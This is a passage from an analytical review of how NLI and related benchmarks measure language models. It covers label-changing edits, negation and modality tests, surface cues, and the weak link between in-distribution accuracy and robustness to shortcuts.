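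The table shows how often this happened, averaged over ten combinations of five editing models and two prompting methods (six combinations for Qwen2.5-72B). The first column is the F1 score on ordinary SNLI pairs. Only BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on SNLI. The other three models are all from 2024.

| Judge | Ordinary SNLI pairs (F1, %) | Edited pairs given the original label (%) |
|---|---|---|
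| Phi-4 14B | 82.9 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 31 |
| Mistral-Large | 85.7 | 41 |
| BERT | 87.5 | 32 |
| RoBERTa | 88.6 | 35 |

The general-purpose models did about as well as the fine-tuned ones, except for Mistral-Large, which did worse. But some of the answers that kept the original label may have been correct, because some edits may not have changed it. Suppose that 7% of the edits failed to change the label, as with GPT-3's edits. A model that was right on 83% of all pairs would then give the original label 14% to 22% of the time, depending on which wrong labels it chose. Phi-4 gave it 28% of the time, which is only a little higher. If a fifth of the edits had failed, those failures and the model's ordinary errors could explain Phi-4's result, but not Mistral-Large's.

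SNLI has been public since 2015, so all of these models may have been trained on its pairs and labels. If a model memorized the label of an original pair and repeated it after the edit, the error would look the same as one caused by a shortcut.

### Models that edit and then judge

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026), Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues had ten models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families write their own edits. Each model first decided, yes or no, whether an SNLI hypothesis follows from its premise. It then edited the premise as little as possible to reverse that answer, and finally judged the edited pair.

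Larger models reversed their answers much more often. With the basic prompt, the rate was 22% for Llama 3.2 1B, 65% for Llama 3.1 8B and 87% for Llama 3.1 70B. It was 53% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and about 94% for the 32B and 72B versions. Across all settings, including a second task on film reviews, each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the rate. The largest model in each family also made about half of its changes to words that people had marked as relevant to the label, compared with a quarter to a third for the smallest.

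These rates don't measure accuracy, as the paper's own example shows. The premise is "An animal is running outside," and the hypothesis says that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field. The model wrongly answers that the hypothesis follows. It then changes "An animal" to "A cat" and answers that the hypothesis doesn't follow. This counts as a success, although the hypothesis doesn't follow from either premise. A low rate is also hard to interpret, because the model may have written bad edits or failed to respond to good ones.

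The results depend heavily on the measure. In the 2025 study of judges, Qwen2.5-32B chose a label other than the original in only about 70% of cases when it judged its own edits. That study used three labels and counted changes from the official label rather than from the model's first answer.

Kalyvas and colleagues had no label-preserving edits for comparison, so a model that changed its answer after any rewording would also have scored well. The edits also changed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the text, so a high score doesn't show that a model would detect a single added "may".

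### "Must", "might" and "not"

The 2023 study *Language models are not naysayers* found that earlier models such as GPT-Neo generally scored below the baseline on NLI pairs with negation. The July 2026 tests by Hasan and colleagues include much newer models and use edits similar to LIT's "may" edit. In one prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. Another prompt replaces "must" with "might", which changes the correct answer from yes to no.

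These are two of fifteen templates. The conclusion follows in eleven of them and not in the other four. The first two number columns below give percent accuracy on questions without a negation. The last two compare questions negated with "incorrect" or "invalid" ("Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?") with the same questions using "not correct" or "not valid".

| Model | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow | "incorrect", "invalid" | "not correct", "not valid" |
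|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.3 | 82.7 | 66.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 99.7 | 3.0 | 35.1 | 35.9 |

Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" almost regardless of the premise, so it would miss nearly every change from "must" to "might". Sonnet 4.6 leaned the same way, but much less. GPT-5.4-mini leaned toward "no", and Gemma 4 31B made almost no errors of either kind. The researchers turned step-by-step reasoning off or to its lowest level where the models allowed it, so some models might do better with more reasoning. They generated the prompts from templates for this benchmark, which makes memorized answers less likely than with SNLI.

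The large losses with "not" are weaker evidence about the models than they seem. In ordinary English, somebody who thinks Savir might be there would answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?", but the correct answer in the benchmark is "no". Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Opus 4.7's answers were consistent with the ordinary reading. It answered "yes" to 66% of the questions with "not", compared with 10% of those with "incorrect" or "invalid".

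Another problem is with negated questions whose conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. If Savir might be at the party, is it false that he will probably be there? The benchmark's answer is "yes", but the premise doesn't settle the matter, so the pair is neutral in NLI terms. A careful reader could answer "no" to both "Is it true?" and "Is it false?"

Gemma 4 31B's scores fit this explanation well. It scored 100% when asked whether a conclusion is valid or invalid, which does have a clear answer. It scored 85% to 88% on the versions with "true" or "false", "correct" or "incorrect", and "probable" or "not probable". A model that answered "no" to all the doubtful questions and got everything else right would score 87%. On "Does it follow?" and "Does it not follow?", Gemma scored 50%, the same as a model that always read the second question as "It follows, doesn't it?"

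The paper's main result, that only nine of 29 models beat chance, therefore understates how well the strongest models do. It is more accurate for the weakest, since only ten models beat chance even on the questions without a negation.

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) shows how often automatic negation goes wrong. The study began with 126,756 generated pairs of prompts with and without a negation. About one in six were discarded because they were ungrammatical, ambiguous, or negated the wrong part of the sentence, which left 105,048.

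### Cues in newer models

Large models can learn the same surface cues as small ones. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) lists features that correlate with particular labels in NLI training data. Entailment is more common when word overlap is above 80%, when the hypothesis is more than five words shorter than the premise, or when either sentence contains a speculative word such as "might". If a model has learned the last cue, adding "may" to a premise pushes the model toward predicting entailment, although the correct label is then usually neutral.

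Word frequency is a less obvious cue. A hypothesis that follows from its premise is often more general than the premise, and general words tend to be more common than specific ones. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that in MNLI, the hypothesis's predicates (mostly verbs) are on average about 5% more common than the premise's when the hypothesis follows, and about 5% less common when it doesn't. In a dataset built from entailment graphs, which record which predicates imply which, they are roughly six times as common when the hypothesis follows. The paper also reports that language models tend to use this cue and that fine-tuning on NLI data makes them rely on it more. Adding "may" doesn't change the main verb, so the cue is usually still there after that edit.

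HANS, in which every hypothesis reuses words from its premise, also remains hard for some models. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the HANS pairs. Only half of the pairs are entailments, so these models correctly labeled at most 11% of the non-entailments, about as few as BERT did in 2019. The 94.7% figure appears to be for models fine-tuned on MNLI, not for GPT-4o, which the study tested with prompts. When the researchers added a formal outline of each sentence's meaning to the input, the models answered "non-entailment" for about 87% of the pairs, which limits their accuracy to about 63%. The outlines changed which answer the models favored but did not teach them to identify who did what to whom.

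Language models reproduce such cues when they write NLI data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models wrote new hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers given only these hypotheses got 86% to 96% of the labels right, compared with about 70% for good hypothesis-only models on the original SNLI. The language models used many of the same strategies as the crowd workers. They may have learned these strategies from SNLI, or the instructions may encourage them. The study used a single prompt, which probably made the hypotheses more uniform.

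### The premise or prior knowledge

A language model can also ignore the premise and judge the hypothesis from what it learned in training. Detecting this requires premises that contradict that knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes such conflicts, though in questions about causes rather than NLI. When the context agreed with common knowledge, GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored between 90% and 100% on yes-or-no questions. The paper takes this as evidence that the models use their knowledge reliably. These scores can't show whether the models read the context, because the context and their knowledge give the same answer, just as a cue and the meaning do on most SNLI items. Cases where context and knowledge conflict are more informative, and the paper describes them as more challenging.

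SNLI is poorly suited to testing for this problem because its sentences mostly describe unnamed people in photographs. Training rarely gives a model any basis for predicting whether the man in a particular photograph wears glasses, though the model may have memorized the example's label.

### One changed word in a coding problem

Three related studies test something other than NLI. In the first, *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (July 2025), Ismailov and Asanova edited 50 programming problems from LeetCode. One kind of edit swapped a single important word, such as "max" for "min", and was repeated up to ten times. They ran each model's program on the original problem's tests and counted it as having adapted if it failed, since a program that still passed had presumably solved the original problem. By this measure, 54% of the programs adapted.

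The true share could be lower, because a program can fail the old tests simply by being wrong, and the models already failed 8% to 15% of the unedited problems. It could also be higher, because some edits may have left the old solution correct. The prompt still contained the original function name, which often describes the original task. When the researchers replaced it with a neutral word, the share that adapted rose to about 66%. LeetCode problems and solutions are widely available online, so the models were probably trained on many of them, and the old name may have helped them reproduce a memorized solution.

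Three models marketed for reasoning (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did no better than GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After a word swap, the reasoning models passed the old tests 1.6 percentage points more often than the other three, but the difference was not significant. Only the Claude pair is the same model with and without reasoning, and all six models are now more than a year old.

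The study also deleted words at random. When most of the text was gone but the function name remained, the models still passed the old tests in about 85% of cases, so they responded more to a meaningful swap than to missing text. But a problem missing most of its words no longer has a definite answer, so random deletion is not a clean label-preserving edit.

### Reversed clauses in French law

Baral's *LexFlip*, from September 2026, contains 373 edits to Quebec statutes that reverse a clause's legal effect but keep 93% of its words. The model judge, deepseek-chat, rated how well the legal meaning was preserved, giving identical clauses 10 out of 10, unrelated ones 1.06 and reversed ones 6.69. Reversal therefore lowered the score by 37% of the gap between identical and unrelated clauses. The drop was 67% of the gap for an NLI model that checked entailment in both directions, but only 2% to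 4% for seven measures of textual similarity.

The judge gave reversed clauses high scores mostly because it was instructed to deduct one point per legal error, and a reversed clause can count as a single error, however serious. In a comparison of prompts, replacing these instructions with a bare request increased the score drop for a reversal from 42% to 69% of the range, about the same as for the NLI model. So the judge could detect the changes, but the scoring scheme gave them little weight.

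The judge's scores also depended on the direction of the edit. Changing "must" to "may" gave an average score of 4.72, while changing "may" to "must" gave 8.02, even though a reader of the statute would need to know about either change.

### Elementary questions asked several times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models, including the newest, on 544 easy questions about text and images, in groups of four closely related questions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all variants in a group. The best result on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

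As with contrast consistency, much of this drop comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would get four in a row right 89% of the time. The researchers wrote new starting questions to avoid leaked answers, but kept only those that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the test is harder than a random sample of easy questions. Visual perception, which has no counterpart in NLI, was involved in 73% of the wrong answers.

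### Which studies compare both kinds of edit

The score in Humanity's First Exam measures stability across variants that change the wording, objects or layout. It doesn't separate variants that change the answer from variants that keep it. The other studies all include edits meant to change the answer, but most lack a good comparison with edits that keep it.

| Study | Edits meant to change the answer | Edits that keep the answer |
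|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, SNLI | yes | none |
| Kalyvas and colleagues, SNLI | yes, but checked only by the model itself | none |
| Hasan and colleagues, modality | yes | names, activities, question wording |
| Ismailov and Asanova, coding (not NLI) | yes | random deletions, at best |
| *LexFlip*, legal texts (not NLI) | yes | none |
| Kelly and colleagues, easy questions (not NLI) | mixed together | mixed together |
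| Thatikonda and colleagues, logic | yes | yes |

In Hasan and colleagues' test, replacing "party" with "meeting" or a similar word doesn't change the correct answer. A model's best and worst accuracy across five such words differed by only 3.4 points on average. Sonnet 4.6 was 35 points less accurate on questions whose conclusion doesn't follow than on those whose conclusion does, but the drop was 2 points for Opus 4.7 and zero for Gemma 4 31B. The best models therefore show hardly any gap, at least on short sentences with a clear question.

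The logic problems still give the most direct comparison, and on one of the two datasets the models clearly did worse when an edit changed the correct answer. Thatikonda and colleagues also applied several label-preserving edits in a row. The total accuracy of Gemma 27B and Qwen 4B hardly moved, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely canceled out. Part of this stability came from the scoring, since problems that allowed fewer edits kept their unedited answers in the total. A small drop in accuracy on label-preserving edits can therefore hide many changed answers, and finding them requires comparing each original with its own edit.

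## What does accuracy on a standard test set measure?

Accuracy on a standard test set estimates how often a model will give the official label on new items from the same source. For SNLI, the source includes the photo captions, the instructions, the workers' habits and the way the researchers settled each label. If P is the distribution of pairs that this procedure produces, the test score of a model f estimates

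A(P) = the probability that f(x) = y for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from P

A score of 93% on about 10,000 test pairs has a margin of error of half a percentage point, as long as nobody used those pairs to train or choose the model.

Competence at NLI also includes handling pairs that SNLI's workers would rarely have written. A(P) barely reflects performance on those pairs, because it weights each kind of pair by its frequency in P. In the part of MNLI that LIT could edit, 0.58% of sentences contain "may". Each pair has two sentences, so at most 1.2% of pairs contain the word, and a model that got all of them wrong would lose at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa-large scored 90% on MNLI both before and after training on LIT's edits, although its accuracy on pairs with "may" rose from 15% to 99%.

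### Four models on the same edits

If accuracy on standard data were a good guide to competence, models that score higher on it would also do better on edited pairs. Li and colleagues report both accuracies for four models trained on ordinary data. The table gives percent accuracy on the development data (the matched part for MNLI) and on two pooled sets of LIT's edits.

| Model | SNLI | Pooled SNLI edits | MNLI | Pooled MNLI edits |
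|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.97 | 46.96 | 84.31 | 69.47 |
| BERT-large | 91.78 | 47.72 | 86.54 | 71.28 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.86 | 47.72 | 88.00 | 71.95 |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.83 | 46.34 | 90.01 | 73.78 |

RoBERTa-large made about a fifth fewer errors than BERT-base on SNLI, but did no better on the pooled edits. On MNLI it made about a third fewer errors and scored 4.3 points higher on the pooled edits. Accuracy therefore seems to be a useful guide to performance on the edits for MNLI but not for SNLI, though that depends on what the pooled sets contain.

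Li and colleagues don't define these sets, and the pooled scores don't match their results for individual edits. Weighting RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the five simple edits by the number of pairs gives about 49% for MNLI, compared with the reported 74%, and 57% to 60% for SNLI, compared with the reported 46%. Including the combined edits lowers both estimates by a few points, but large mismatches remain.

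The MNLI set probably includes unedited pairs. The notes to *LIT auto gen contrast set* mention data that combine the originals with the simple edits, and a mixture of 60% unedited pairs and 40% edits would reproduce all four MNLI scores to within 0.3 points. Unedited pairs can't explain the SNLI scores, because they would push the expected score even higher. A set in which 55% of the edits change the label would fit the SNLI scores, but only about 40% of the simple edits change it in the published counts. For the models that Li and colleagues trained on edited pairs, both mixtures fit less well, though still within two points. The makeup of the sets is still a guess, so the 46% and 74% don't establish a difference between the two datasets.

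If the guess about MNLI is right, most of the 4.3-point rise comes from the unedited pairs, since average accuracy on the simple edits rose by only about 1.5 points. Separate results for each edit avoid this problem. On MNLI, the larger model was more accurate than the smaller one on clefts and passives, but barely so on "may" and the tense mismatches. The table gives the results for each edit on SNLI.

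| Edit | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it-cleft | 90.94 | 91.25 | 92.42 | 92.03 |
| passive | 89.46 | 89.98 | 90.67 | 92.23 |
| "may" in the premise | 8.62 | 6.96 | 5.97 | 5.41 |
| future premise, past hypothesis | 5.41 | 7.21 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| past premise, future hypothesis | 32.39 | 47.89 | 46.48 | 30.28 |

With "may", scores on the edited pairs fell as accuracy on SNLI rose, mostly because there were fewer lucky answers. BERT-base got 78 of the 905 edited pairs right, but it had mislabeled 53 of those before the edit, most likely as neutral. RoBERTa-large made fewer errors on the originals, so only 31 of its 49 correct answers were of this kind. BERT-base was right both before and after the edit on only 25 pairs, and RoBERTa-large on 18, so neither model could handle "may".

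The results for a past premise follow no trend. They come from 142 pairs and one training run per model, so the 16-point jumps may be due to random variation in training.

These four models are closely related and their SNLI scores span less than two points, so a comparison with later models is more informative. In the 2025 study of judges, Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.6 on ordinary SNLI pairs, three points below a fine-tuned RoBERTa, though Qwen is generally far more capable. It had not been fine-tuned on SNLI, which would have taught it the dataset's conventions, such as when workers labeled a doubtful pair neutral. A ranking by SNLI accuracy reflects knowledge of those conventions as well as skill at inference.

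### When is a cue an error?

Gardner and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* that a model can exploit artifacts on any test set from the same source as its training data, but will fail on examples where no single word predicts the label. On this view, accuracy overstates competence wherever shortcuts work, which is why the 2020 paper on contrast sets also reports consistency.

The earlier formula for a model that follows a cue on a share k of the items, kg + (1 − k)q, gives the size of the overstatement. With two labels, an uninformative cue is right half of the time, so g would drop to one half and the score to

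k/2 + (1 − k)q

This is the average of the model's accuracy on the originals and its accuracy on label-changing edits that keep the cue. The model that scored 92% and 44% in the earlier example would get 68%. With three labels, the originals count for one third and the edits for two thirds, if the edits change the label to each of the other two equally often.

Kaushik and colleagues' new premises meet that condition, because each hypothesis occurs once with each label. BERT's score is then (90.4 + 2 × 54.3) / 3, or 66.3%. For the hypothesis-only model, the same calculation gives (69.0 + 2 × 15.4) / 3, or 33.3%, the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy is 24 points lower when the hypothesis alone doesn't help predict the label. Doubtful labels could account for up to about 12 of those points, if they are as common among the new premises as in the sample of crowd edits that other researchers relabeled.

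Others object that relying on a cue is not an error if the cue holds wherever people use the model. Eisenstein imagines restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi complaints. Suppose 80% of the pizza reviews are positive and 80% of the sushi reviews are negative. A model that uses only the dish to predict the label would be right 80% of the time, both on these reviews and on new ones from the same customers. Among customers with the opposite taste, it would be right 20% of the time. The original reviews don't show which customers will write the next ones, so Eisenstein concludes that people can identify the dangerous cues only if they know the subject. As a guide, he suggests that how often people say something varies between sources much more than what their words mean.

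Dataset builders cannot remove every cue either. Eisenstein shows that the number of conditions for making each word uninformative grows with the size of the grammar, so natural text will almost never meet them all. Schwartz and Stanovsky warn that balancing combinations of words as well would eventually leave nothing to learn.

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter out easy items and larger models then solve what is left. On HellaSWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, accuracy rose from 47% for the first models to 93%. They attribute such gains to models finding subtler correlations. But better understanding could also raise accuracy, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

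Schwartz and Stanovsky regard some correlations as useful defaults, but ordinary accuracy doesn't reward a model for indicating when it is relying only on one. They gave a RoBERTa-large model a review whose writer was greatly surprised that a film differed from their expectations. The surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant, but the model classified the review as positive with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather let models abstain or ask for more information. Choosing the neutral label in NLI is different from abstaining, because it means claiming that the premise leaves the matter open, and a model can be unsure about that too.

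I think it is reasonable for a system that sorts real reviews to rely on cues that are reliable in those reviews. That argument is weak support for SNLI accuracy, because hardly anyone needs a model to label sentences that crowd workers wrote on request. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced NLI data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. A model that predicts contradiction from "nobody" has therefore learned a cue that is reliable only within the dataset.

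Finding such cues in a dataset doesn't prove that a model relies on them, as Srikanth and Rudinger argue from their rewritten premises. Elazar and colleagues reply that models given the full input may still rely on them, depending on the task and the data. How much test accuracy overstates a model's ability therefore has to be measured for each model, and a hypothesis-only score doesn't measure it.

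### Do tests from other sources reveal shortcuts?

A common alternative is to test a model on data from a different source (out-of-distribution data). This can reveal reliance on shortcuts only if the cues change along with the source. The mismatched part of MNLI covers new genres, but its examples were written using the same procedure. Each of the four models in LIT scored within half a point of its accuracy on the matched part. This is evidence that the models can handle new genres, but not that they avoid annotation artifacts.

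In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) find this problem in most leading benchmarks of robustness to misleading cues. On these benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better out of distribution, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a change of source can reveal reliance on a cue, and show that the pattern should not be strong when those conditions hold. The SNLI pairs with "may" pass this check, since accuracy on them fell as ordinary accuracy rose. But the check can't rule out other causes of the fall, such as wrong labels.

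Average accuracy can hide failures on part of a test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found coherent subsets of common benchmarks where out-of-distribution accuracy does not rise with ordinary accuracy, although it does overall. Similarly, LIT's pooled MNLI score rises with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on the tense mismatches does not.

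Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, directly tested how well such benchmarks reveal shortcuts. They measured how much ten models trained on SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, relied on five known shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. For each shortcut, they divided SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut could solve and those it couldn't, and calculated the relative drop in accuracy from the first group to the second.

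They then ranked the models by average reliance and by accuracy on each dataset, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if they agree on none. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, ignoring ties.

| Test data | Kendall's tau | Pairs of models in the same order (%) |
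|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 90.5 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 88 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 87.5 |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 85 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 62.5 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 54.5 |

Accuracy on NaturalQuestions was nearly useless for finding the models that rely least on shortcuts, and accuracy on SearchQA was not much better. Ordinary SQuAD accuracy was far better than either. T5-large scored highest on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average drop was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for the model that relied least on shortcuts. A high tau therefore doesn't guarantee that the top-scoring model on a benchmark is the one that relies least on shortcuts.

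The differences at the top of the table are too small to interpret. Ten models form only 45 pairs, so TriviaQA's lead over SQuAD amounts to two or three pairs. (Elsewhere, the paper gives TriviaQA's tau as 0.87.) For two unrelated rankings of ten models, tau has a standard error of about 0.25, so SearchQA's value could easily be chance. SQuAD also has an advantage because the researchers measured reliance on the same validation questions. A model that fails where the shortcuts don't work loses accuracy on SQuAD and shows a larger drop, so the two rankings are bound to agree somewhat.

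Averaging also hides differences between shortcuts and datasets here. SQuAD accuracy had a tau of 0.81 with reliance on the distance between answer and question words, but 0.27 with reliance on answer length. For NaturalQuestions accuracy and reliance on answer length, tau was −0.47, so models that did better on that dataset tended to rely more on this shortcut.

Some benchmarks may be weak because they contain the same shortcuts as SQuAD. To test this, Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on each dataset and measured its reliance on shortcuts in the same way. The average drop was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, about the same for NaturalQuestions, but 15.3% for TriviaQA and 16.2% for SearchQA. The datasets evidently share shortcuts, but this doesn't explain why some make better tests than others, since TriviaQA had the highest tau and one of the largest drops. The researchers suspect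 that unusual formatting in SearchQA and NaturalQuestions matters more.

The study did not extend to NLI, where only three known shortcuts could be identified. Its results are still a reason not to treat a good score on another dataset as evidence that a model avoids shortcuts, unless somebody has checked that the cues differ between the datasets.

### What to report

In-distribution accuracy is still worth reporting, because it is precise and a model that scores badly on it has not learned the task. A paper that makes a claim about competence should also report accuracy for each type of edit, contrast consistency alongside the value expected if errors were independent, and the share of edited labels that people accept. The table gives these measures for RoBERTa-large after ordinary SNLI training, in percent except for the number of pairs. The consistency figures use the corrected reading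 of those published for LIT.

| Edit | Pairs | Originals (a) | Edited pairs (b) | Independent errors (a × b) | Contrast consistency | Labels experts accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it-cleft | about 1,000 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 91.3 | 92 |
| passive | 586 | 95.0 | 92.2 | 87.6 | 90.8 | 92 |
| "may" in the premise | 905 | 95.9 | 5.4 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 76 |
| future premise, past hypothesis | 111 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 76 |
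| past premise, future hypothesis | 142 | 95.8 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 26.8 | 76 |

Baseline accuracy should be measured on the original versions of the edited pairs, as it is here. RoBERTa-large scored 92.8% on all of SNLI but 97.3% on the originals of the future-premise edits, so subtracting its accuracy on the edited pairs from the overall score would understate its loss. Label-changing and label-preserving edits need separate rows, and a pooled score is useful only if the paper states what it combines.

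The independence baseline keeps readers from mistaking ordinary errors for shortcuts. If the edits in a set differ in difficulty, the baseline should be the product of their separate accuracies. The range of consistency that those accuracies allow is also useful. For a future premise, the range is 0.9% to 3.6%, and the model's consistency is at the bottom, meaning it got both items right in as few pairs as its accuracies allowed. For clefts, the range is 85.9% to 92.0%, and the model's consistency is near the top.

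The last column is the weakest part of the table because it is based on only 100 pairs and doesn't give separate figures for individual edits. Annotators should label a sample of each type without knowing the intended label. Their agreement limits what a high score can mean, as the 99% scores after training on LIT's edits showed.

With little extra work, researchers could train each model several times and publish its answer to every pair. The repeated runs would show whether differences like the 16-point jumps for a past premise are real. The published answers would let others calculate consistency under any definition, and would have shown what LIT's pooled sets contain. Even then, a model that did well in every column would have handled only the edits that somebody thought to write.
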